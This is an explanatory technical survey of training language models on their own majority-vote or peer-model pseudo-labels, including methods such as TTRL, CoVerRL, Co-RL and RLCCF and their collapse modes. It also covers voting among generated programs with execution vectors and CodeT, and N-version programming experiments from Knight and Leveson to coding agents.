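*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed a training loop much like TTRL's, on the expectation that it would help as long as the majority vote stayed more accurate than a single sample. That condition can't last, because training makes the samples agree, and once they all agree the vote is no better than any one of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites the paper as an example of label-free training that can collapse, and He and colleagues also saw a collapse in their longer runs.

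Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the problem the "consensus trap" in *CoVerRL*. They ran TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the MATH training problems and tracked how often the pseudo-labels and the individual rewards were correct. Pseudo-label accuracy stayed at about 70% throughout, while reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%.

At first, the rewards are more accurate than the labels because of the "Lucky Hit" effect, which depends on the model's answers varying widely. As the answers converge, more of the wrong rollouts match the wrong pseudo-label and earn a reward. If every rollout agreed, the rewards would be right only as often as the labels are, which is about 70% of the time.

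Collapse can go much further than a few persistent errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases, the model's reasoning reached the correct result (68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$), but it then gave 0 as its final answer. All the rollouts did the same, so they all earned the full reward for an answer that did not depend on the question.

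Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual MATH-500 problems through TTRL training. By the end, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance had degraded on 53.8% of the problems, and only 0.2% counted as newly learned. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 13.8% and 0.6%. The usual measure, pass@1, did not reveal these losses. Qwen3-4B degraded on only 0.8% of the problems because it already solved 74.4% of them reliably, so the vote mostly reinforced correct answers.

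### Can a model check its own majority?

Discarding questions with low agreement helps only early in training. Pan and colleagues dropped questions where the majority answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes. The remaining labels were more accurate at first, but agreement soon rose on every question and the advantage disappeared.

Their own method, CoVerRL, has the model check its solutions as well as write them. They call this second role a verifier, although it is the same network with a different prompt and not an outside check. Each round has four steps:

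1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the majority answer becomes the provisional pseudo-label.
2. The model reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer and judges each one correct or wrong. The program keeps the question only if more than half of the judgments are "correct".
3. The model also judges a solution that reached the least common answer. It earns a reward for calling majority solutions correct and this one wrong.
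4. Where it has judged a solution wrong, the model tries to revise it, and earns a reward if the revision matches the pseudo-label.

Step 3 trains the checking role on labels from the same vote it is supposed to check. This can still work if the labels are right more often than not and the model learns what faulty reasoning looks like in general. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong solutions that the checks caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while they rejected only about 5% of correct ones. Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, compared with 70% for TTRL.

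Pan and colleagues report that CoVerRL beat TTRL by 4.7 to 5.9 points, averaged over four benchmarks, for three small models. Those figures were measured with a chance to revise the answer at test time, and on the first attempt the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points. Some of the difference may also come from the limit on how much one training update can raise a response's probability, which they loosened for CoVerRL but not for TTRL.

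The results depend on how the model is trained to check solutions. When the program used a model's judgments as a filter without training the model to make them, first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.6%, about the same as TTRL's 65.1%. In another variant, which did not balance the examples of correct and wrong solutions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to reject everything and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

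*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, which addresses the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. Where a suitable tool exists, this check is safer because its errors don't come from the model that produced the votes.

### When consensus training made chart reading worse

Khanbayov and Kurban found that the same loop can do harm without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 questions about bar, line and scatter charts, using the model's own most common answer across eight drawings of each chart as the label. They kept 100 questions about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes out of training.

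They did this five times, with three random seeds on one dataset and one seed on each of two others. On the chart types kept out of training, single-answer accuracy fell in every run, and the accuracy of the eight-way vote fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. On the types used in training, the accuracy of the vote fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points, while single-answer accuracy fell in three runs and rose by 0.6 and 1.0 points in the other two.

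Scatter charts show the mechanism best, because the model's original majority was wrong on many of them. Its single-answer accuracy on these charts started between 20% and 32%, then stayed roughly level in the three runs on the first dataset but fell to between 0% and 6% on the other two. Agreement also became a worse predictor of correctness in every run for all the chart types used in training.

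This result conflicts with one by Kaya and colleagues. Khanbayov and Kurban report that fine-tuning on a similar consensus improved that team's results on nine benchmarks. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Kaya and colleagues altered natural images and combined the model's predictions token by token, while Khanbayov and Kurban redrew charts and took the most common final answer. A plausible explanation is that the majority was right more often on Kaya's benchmarks, but neither experiment tests this. It is also unclear how much of the loss on pie and logarithmic charts came from wrong labels, and how much from fine-tuning on a small set of other charts. Fine-tuning on the same set with the true answers would separate these two effects.

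### Random rewards as a control

A rise in accuracy also needs a control, because it doesn't prove that the pseudo-labels taught the model anything. One good control is to reward each rollout by coin toss, keeping the model, the questions and the number of updates the same. Correct and wrong rollouts then have the same expected advantage, zero, so the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

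If accuracy still rises when the rewards are random, something other than the vote must be the cause. Training may have strengthened a habit that the model already had, or taught it to finish its responses before the token limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) among the evidence that gains can come from uninformative rewards or from test questions that leaked into a model's earlier training data. Only the gain beyond that of the random-reward run is evidence for the vote. Both runs have to start from the same model, since models differ in the habits that training can strengthen.

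Comparing a run trained on random labels with one trained on true labels, where the rewards are always right, shows how much correct labels matter for a given model and set of questions. If the two runs give similar results, the experiment can't show that one source of pseudo-labels is better than another.

### How Co-RL exchanges labels

Co-RL changes one thing about TTRL, which is where the pseudo-label comes from. For two models, A and B, each training step goes as follows:

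1. Both models sample 12 responses to the same question, without seeing each other's work.
2. The program finds each model's majority answer.
3. A's responses earn a reward of 1 if they match B's majority answer and 0 otherwise. B's responses earn rewards for matching A's.
4. GRPO compares each response only with others from the same model, and updates the two models separately.

The two models share no weights, and neither one's answers count in the vote that sets its own label. Yang and colleagues arrange three models in a ring, so that each takes its labels from the one before it.

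For a question with two possible answers, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the models' chances of being correct, and let $V(p)$ be the chance that a vote among $K$ rollouts is correct. Under the same assumptions as before, the two models change at the rates

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,\bigl(2V(p_B)-1\bigr), \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,\bigl(2V(p_A)-1\bigr).$$

The factor $q$ is always positive and affects only how fast A changes. Whether A improves or gets worse depends entirely on B. If B is right more often than not, A improves, even if A is almost always wrong.

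If both models start above 50%, both rise to 100%, and if both start below 50%, both fall to zero. If A starts below 50% and B above, A rises because B gives it mostly correct labels, and B falls because A gives it mostly wrong ones. If A reaches 50% first, both models then give mostly correct labels and rise to 100%. If B reaches it first, both fall to zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that A gets there first exactly when

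$$p_A + p_B > 1,$$

or in other words when B starts further above 50% than A starts below it. The proof uses the function

$$F(p) = \int_{1/2}^{p} \frac{2V(u)-1}{q(u)}\,du,$$

which is zero at $p = 1/2$ and grows equally in both directions. The difference $F(p_A) - F(p_B)$ stays constant during training. The model that starts closer to 50% has the smaller $F$, so it keeps the smaller $F$ and reaches zero first.

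One example of Co-RL, in which each model trains on the other's majority answer, uses two models with opposite strengths. Model A is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and model B 20%, and the figures are reversed on the other half, so each model averages 55%. If each trains on its own majority answer, it reaches 100% on the half it was good at and falls to 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. With Co-RL, both models reach 100% because their accuracies add up to more than 1 on every question (0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1). The weaker model's accuracy on each question also changes faster than the stronger model's. According to the equations, with three rollouts per model, it initially rises nearly four times as fast as the stronger model's falls.

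The example depends on the sum being just above 1. If the accuracies were 80% and 10%, the sum would be 0.9. Training on their own majorities would still leave the two models with an average accuracy of 50%, but Co-RL would take both to zero. Under the theorem, Co-RL enlarges the set of questions that both models end up getting right and the set that both get wrong by the same amount. If the starting pairs $(p_A, p_B)$ were spread evenly over all possible values, the two methods would finish with the same average accuracy. Co-RL does better only if a confidently correct model is paired with a mildly mistaken one more often than a confidently mistaken model is paired with a mildly correct one.

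Wrong labels can do less harm to Co-RL in real training than in the theorem, which treats all wrong answers as a single answer. If B's majority answer to a mathematics problem is wrong and A never gave it, all of A's rollouts earn 0 and GRPO makes no update. A wrong label from another model is therefore often harmless, whereas a model's own majority answer always matches at least one of its rollouts. This protection mostly disappears on yes/no questions, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

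Before any training, Yang and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 500 MATH problems. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B did so on 5.2% of the problems. The rate was 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pairing models from different families did not always reduce shared wrong answers, though. Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, which come from different developers, gave the same wrong answer on 4.4% of the problems, the same rate as two samples from Qwen2.5-3B.

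### What Co-RL achieved

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models on the harder problems in the MATH training set. Each pair had a Qwen model and a Llama model, with about 3 billion parameters each in the smaller pair and 7 or 8 billion in the larger. The best version of their method, Co-RL+, also gave one model in each pair a reworded copy of every question. For example, a question about the vertical asymptotes of a graph became one about the temperature of a chemical reaction over time, with the same answer.

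The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in programming, and GPQA in science). The fourth column shows the best result among four methods in which a model generates its own rewards, including TTRL.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Best self-rewarding method | Co-RL+ | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
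| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ scored highest for all four models, beating the best self-rewarding method by 0.8 to 2.0 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, that method was RENT, which rewards a model for being confident in each token it writes and does not use voting.

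Co-RL+ even beat training on true labels. Its labels cannot be more accurate than the true ones, so its lead must come from something else. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead comes from GPQA, where Co-RL+ scored 31.3% and true-label training scored 24.2%, a difference of 14 questions out of 198. True-label training did better on all three mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-3B, even TTRL beat true-label training on two of the three, GSM8K and MATH-500. Given these reversals, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence about label quality. The comparison also lacks a random-reward run, which would show how much any training on these problems would have helped.

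Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics in their main experiments, so the gains in programming and science are transfer from that training. Those gains don't show whether agreement between models is a good label for a program or a scientific claim. In one additional experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they added programming and web-sourced questions to the training set. Co-RL averaged 63.0%, compared with 58.2% for TTRL and 58.9% for CoMAS, in which a language model judges the exchanges between several models. Because they trained on all the questions together, the result doesn't show what the programming questions contributed.

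The largest difference between the methods appeared late in training. TTRL collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, finishing about 22 points behind Co-RL on MATH-500 with both models. In the main results, the gaps between TTRL and Co-RL+ on that benchmark are only 2.0 and 4.6 points. Stopping TTRL early would apparently remove most of the difference, but choosing when to stop would require labelled problems, because agreement does not reveal a collapse. In domains without labels, stability may be the stronger reason to use a second model.

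### Does disagreement cause the gain?

If a second model helps by making different mistakes, pairs that disagree more should gain more. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of Co-RL. At the end of training, the two models' majority answers matched on 79.8% of problems when the models came from the same family, 68.4% when they came from different families, and 60.4% when the reworded questions were added. Average accuracy rose as agreement fell.

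Across 12 runs, the correlation between disagreement and improvement over TTRL was 0.88. This is strong, but it comes from comparing different versions of the method on the same model, and those versions differ in more than their level of disagreement. For example, the reworded questions also give one model more varied training material. Disagreement also isn't useful in itself, since a partner that answered at random would disagree almost all the time.

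An experiment with partners of unequal strength gives more direct support. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.8% when it learned from the votes of a fixed, weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above the 54.9% it reached on its own votes. When the two models trained together, the 7B model reached 57.4%. It reached 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from another family, as its partner. So the learner did not need a stronger model to learn from, and it gained more when its partner was also learning.

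Co-RL trains two models and TTRL trains one, so a fair comparison has to give both methods the same amount of computation. Yang and colleagues trained both models in each pair separately with TTRL, then gave every method eight votes per test question. When they pooled votes, each model contributed four. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

| Who votes | TTRL | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|
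| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both, pooled | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both, pooled | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Co-RL scored higher in every row, so its advantage doesn't come just from training or consulting two models. But the 10-point gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is suspect. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the TTRL-trained model scored 65.7% with eight votes but 77.9% with a single response in the main results. Voting rarely lowers accuracy by 12 points, so the difference may come from the choice of checkpoint or how the program extracted the answers. The gap for this model averages 4.4 points on the other two benchmarks. The gaps in the remaining rows range from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

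### Pooling the votes of several models

An earlier method, RLCCF, adds other models' votes to the learner's own. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on 700 unlabelled MATH problems. All four voted on each problem, and the winning answer became the pseudo-label for all of them. RLCCF weights each model's votes by its self-consistency, the share of its samples that give its own most common answer.

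The weights let one confident model outvote two less confident ones. Suppose three models give ten answers each. The first gives the answer 12 nine times, and the other two each give 15 six times, with the rest of their answers scattered. In a plain count, 15 wins by twelve votes to nine. With the weights, 12 scores 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and 15 scores 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, so 12 wins.

Giving confident models more weight helps if they are more often right, and on MATH-500 Yuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between self-consistency and accuracy. But training raises self-consistency on wrong answers as well as right ones, so the weights may become less informative as training proceeds. Their theoretical argument for pooling also assumes that the models' biases are independent and average to zero. Measured error correlations between real models contradict this assumption.

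RLCCF improved only slightly on TTRL. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, it was ahead by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5 for GLM-4-9B, 0.2 for InternLM3-8B-Instruct and 1.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the four models voted together, their accuracy was 48.7% before training, 48.1% after each had trained alone with TTRL, and 50.9% after RLCCF. TTRL had improved every model individually but not their joint accuracy. These differences are also small, and two of the benchmarks have few questions, but they fit what one would expect if separate training makes each model more certain of its own mistakes.

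Yuan and colleagues also paired a mathematics model with a programming model on 100 problems from each field. The pair improved steadily and did better overall than either model alone. In the programming problems, the model had to predict the output of a given program, so the answers were short enough to compare directly, as in mathematics.

RLCCF pools votes from the learner and other models, while Co-RL takes the learner's label from its partner alone. A pooled vote uses more evidence, so its label should be more accurate when the models are about equally good. But the learner still helps to choose its own label, and its influence is greatest where it is most confident. Co-RL removes that influence, but the learner is then trained on the partner's answer even when its own was right. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same models and problems.

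### Peer labels in supervised fine-tuning

Liu, who derived the formula for the shared-error floor, ran the most direct comparison of label sources. The learner wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, then trained to imitate up to two per problem whose answers matched the label. The label was the learner's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer, and nothing else varied. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two learners.

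| Learner | Test | Own majority | Other models' consensus | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| | GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| | GPQA | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| | GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| | GPQA | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

The smaller learner scored clearly higher on MATH-500 when trained on the other models' labels than on its own, and it got most of the improvement that true answers gave. But all three labelling models were larger than the learner, and two specialized in mathematics. Their labels may have helped because the models were more accurate, rather than because they made different errors.

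Neither the other models' labels nor the learner's own were clearly better for the larger learner. Liu writes that the other models' labels matched or beat the learner's own on every benchmark, but the learner's own did slightly better on MATH-500 and GPQA. He explains the narrower gap by saying that a stronger model's majority is already reliable enough to learn from.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On GSM8K, the larger learner gained 1.7 points from training on true answers and 5.7 from training on the other models' consensus, even though the consensus can only match the true answers or be wrong. If that reversal is mostly noise, the 3-point advantage on MATH-500 that makes the case for the smaller learner might be too. The label source also stops mattering when a model has little left to learn from the problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,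 which already scored 76% on MATH-500, did not improve with any of the three label sources, including the true answers.

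## What does it mean for two programs to agree?

Two programs agree if they return the same outputs for the same inputs. This definition allows a vote among programs, which have no final answer to compare, but the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Programs that agree on every input tried can all be wrong, and experiments from 1986 to 2026 have found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

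### Comparing behaviour instead of text

The text of two programs is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. To find the largest number in a list, one program might sort the list and take the last element, while another goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. These programs give the same result even though their code has little in common. Nearly identical programs can also give different results, since changing a single `<` to `<=` can change the output.

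Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 contest problems to measure how similar programs were in their code and in the tests they failed. They scored the similarity of the code's text and structure with CodeBLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. Python programs looked less alike than C++ programs (0.41 against 0.58), but of the five languages tested, Python programs were the most likely to fail the same tests as each other.

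Ideally, a checker would prove that two programs agree on every possible input. No general procedure can do this for arbitrary programs, although *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) pursues the idea with symbolic methods. The usual approach is to run each program on a fixed set of inputs and record its outputs. This list of outputs is the program's execution vector. For program $i$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$, it is

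$$\mathbf{o}_i = (o_{i,1}, \dots, o_{i,K}).$$

Two correct programs can produce different outputs. They can add the same decimal numbers in a different order and get results that differ in the last digit. Some problems also have several valid outputs, such as finding a shortest route between two points when there is more than one. Nogueira and colleagues removed six problems of this kind from their set.

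### Known outputs, shared inputs and model-written tests

How much agreement can contribute depends on what is available for testing the programs:

- **Trusted tests with known outputs.** These are a verifier. Each program passes or fails on its own, and it doesn't matter how many others return the same thing, so there is no need for a vote.
- **Inputs without known outputs.** The programs can only be compared with each other. Agreement between them takes the place of the missing outputs.
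- **Tests written by a model.** Each test has an input and an expected output, but the expected output may be wrong. A failed test can mean a mistake in the program or a mistake in the test.

Inputs are usually much easier to produce than complete tests. Writing a valid input only requires understanding the format, but a complete test also needs the expected output, and finding that means solving the problem for that input.

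### Voting on execution vectors

Suppose five programs should each return the largest number in a list, or `None` if the list is empty. Programs A and B are correct, but C, D and E return 0 for an empty list.

| Program | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[-5, -2]` | `[]` | Programs with the same vector | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | None | 2 | 9 |
| B | 3 | −2 | None | 2 | 9 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
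| D | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| E | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The simplest vote groups programs with identical execution vectors and picks one from the largest group. In the example, the three wrong programs form the largest group, so the vote picks one of them. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used this kind of grouping in 2022 to reduce about 100,000 candidate programs per problem to ten submissions.

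Requiring identical vectors can split the vote when programs differ on only a few inputs. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, studied a more forgiving rule, functional majority voting. It first discards programs that crash, time out or produce invalid output on any input. It then gives each remaining program one point for every input on which it matches another program:

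$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}].$$

The program with the highest score wins. In the example, A matches B on three inputs and each of the other programs on two, for a score of 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. C matches D and E on three inputs each, and A and B on two each, for a score of 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10.

Partial credit helps when the wrong programs share few outputs with the rest. Suppose one program is correct on three inputs, two others each give a unique wrong answer on a different input, and two more return identical wrong answers on all three. Grouping picks one of the identical pair. Under functional majority voting, the correct program gets two points from each program with a single mistake, so it scores 4 and every other program scores 3.

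Partial credit does not help with the empty list, because the right and wrong programs match equally often on every other input. Adding more ordinary lists would not change the result. If only one of $K$ inputs is the empty list, the wrong programs score $4K-2$ and the correct ones $4K-3$. A trusted test requiring `None` for the empty list would reject C, D and E.

### When a model also writes the tests

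Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write both the programs and the tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. If $S_x$ is the set of programs in a group and $S_y$ the set of tests they pass, the group's score is

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

CodeT then picks a program from the highest-scoring group, so a group can be chosen for having more programs, passing more tests, or both. Unlike an execution vector, this comparison records only whether a program passed each test, so two programs that fail the same tests with different outputs still go in the same group.

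In the example with five programs, suppose the model writes four tests with ordinary lists and three that expect `None` for the empty list. A and B pass all seven, so their group scores 2 × 7 = 14. C, D and E pass four, so their group scores 3 × 4 = 12 and loses despite being the majority. But if the model also writes one test that expects 0 for the empty list, the wrong group scores 3 × 5 = 15 and wins again.

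Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but some generated program passes it. A toxic test gives points to wrong programs, and it is most harmful when the model misunderstands the problem the same way in both its programs and its tests. CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. Voting in mathematics also depends on the second assumption.

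Using the tests worked better than counting programs alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a single program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was correct 47.0% of the time. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group, as AlphaCode did, raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. With a weaker model, CodeGen, grouping alone lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.3%, while CodeT raised it to 36.7%. On hard contest problems, CodeT raised code-davinci-002's accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

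Better tests help even if the programs stay the same. When InCoder, another weak model, used tests from code-davinci-002 instead of its own, CodeT's accuracy on a second benchmark of short problems rose from 34.4% to 50.3%. Part of CodeT's benefit can therefore come from a more capable test writer rather than from agreement itself.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares CodeT with two other ways to read the same table of passes and failures. MaxPass picks the programs that pass the most tests, even if there are only a few of them. $\mathcal{B}^4$ estimates which programs and tests are correct, using prior assumptions about how often wrong programs pass wrong tests.

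MaxPass would choose correctly in the empty-list example, even with the toxic test, because A and B still pass more tests than the other programs. But it would fail on a HumanEval problem described by Chen and colleagues, where the task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. In that case, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. CodeT chose the correct group because that group was twice as large. MaxPass therefore depends on reliable tests, while CodeT can still choose correctly with some bad ones if enough of the programs are correct.

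*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's scoring rule to check tests, discarding the invalid ones and keeping the rest as a test suite.

### How well does agreement choose a program?

Launer and colleagues tested functional majority voting on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, with 64 programs per problem. They compared it with semantic voting, which converts each program's text into a vector of numbers and picks the program most similar to the others on average. They also compared it with GenCluster, which groups programs by their outputs and has a language model judge the groups.

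A single program from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, was correct 37.7% of the time. Semantic voting on the model's programs reached 48.1%, and GenCluster reached 52.7%. Functional majority voting beat semantic voting for every model tested and matched or beat GenCluster, without extra calls to a language model.

For the related model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, functional majority voting raised accuracy from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so voting gave a little over half the improvement that always choosing a correct program, when there was one, would have given.

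These results depend on good test inputs, which the benchmark supplied. Launer and colleagues hid the correct outputs from the vote but used the same inputs for voting and grading. The inputs therefore included every edge case that counted toward the grade, so a wrong program could not agree with a correct one on every input. Launer and colleagues say that a model can reliably write inputs when none are available, but they did not test the vote with such inputs.

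Liu also took test inputs from a benchmark when studying agreement between four different models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. For each problem, each model wrote one program, and Liu compared the programs' outputs on an average of 24.5 inputs. The chosen program passed the held-out tests on 95.2% of the 147 problems where all four programs agreed, and on 52.9% of the 17 problems where they did not all agree.

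Unanimity was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but it filtered out fewer wrong programs than the percentages suggest. Seven of the 15 failures were on problems where the vote was unanimous, so rejecting every split vote would have left almost half of the failures undetected. The vote was also less accurate overall than the best single model (90.9% against 93.3%), but it can be used without the labels needed to identify that model.

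Both studies used problems that the models could often solve. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tried much harder ones from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Their method, GenCluster, has five steps:

1. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, writes 5,000 programs for each part of a problem.
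2. The same model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input is valid. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, until it has 100 inputs.
3. GenCluster runs the candidate programs and groups those with identical outputs.
4. One program from each group plays ten matches against programs from other groups. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one.
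5. GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

This scored 446.75 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal. When Samadi and colleagues ranked the groups by size instead, they scored 299.87, about the same as the 300.10 they got by submitting programs at random. Correct programs were so rare on these problems that the largest groups were usually wrong. Grouping was still useful because it reduced the number of programs to judge.

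### What matching outputs leave out

A vote can't detect a mistake on an input that nobody tried. If the empty list were missing from the earlier example, all five programs would agree even though three of them are wrong. Samadi and colleagues warn that model-written inputs can miss rare corner cases. Adding inputs separates more wrong programs from the correct ones, but in their experiment it also produced more, smaller groups to choose from.

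Programs can agree because they misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The sum is meant to include only the first and last numbers, but in the run that Chen and colleagues examined, the top-ranked programs added every number. For `[2, 5, 3]`, the intended sum is 5, which gives ascending order, but the full sum is 10, which gives descending order.

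Security needs its own tests. Several programs might look up a customer by pasting the customer's name directly into a database command. They would all return the same correct records for ordinary names, but they would also all let an attacker enter a command instead of a name. Unless the test inputs include such an attack, the programs agree and the vote does not expose the flaw. *DualGauge* (2025) therefore benchmarks generated programs on both security and function.

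Comparing outputs also reveals almost nothing about speed or maintainability. A time limit removes the slowest programs, but two programs that finish within it count as equal even if one takes a hundred times as long. Clear names, sensible structure and ease of modification don't affect the outputs, so a vote on outputs can't reward them.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers had the idea of voting among programs long before language models could write them. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. The method's expected reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

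Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

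Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 true/false outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs on which more than one program failed.

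Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that the second got wrong. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

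Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a majority of an average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that figure would have been about 1.

The reply answers several years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Avizienis objected that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and that the experiment had not followed the proper method. Other objections were the project's small size, inadequate testing, and the different results of the critics' own experiments.

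Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted faults in the programs without testing whether failures were independent. Their strongest evidence came from a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. The study used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it.

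Another objection, from Mark Joseph, is that when a majority of programs fail, the vote produces a wrong result only if they fail in the same way. This is a fair distinction, since programs with different wrong outputs do not add to each other's votes. But the results were identical when Knight and Leveson took a separate vote on each of the 241 outputs. Each output is either true or false, so two programs that get one wrong always agree on it.

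Neither side showed that voting among programs is useless or always safe. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied, and said that N-version programming might still reach the required reliability with more versions.

### Do different AI models write the same bugs?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. It gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests.

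On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the coding tool did not remove the overlap. The 17 Rust programs alone had 419 shared failures, when about five would be expected under independence.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis suggests that this one was a mathematical mistake. They did find an ambiguity elsewhere in the specification, about how to compare angles close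 to a threshold.

A majority vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

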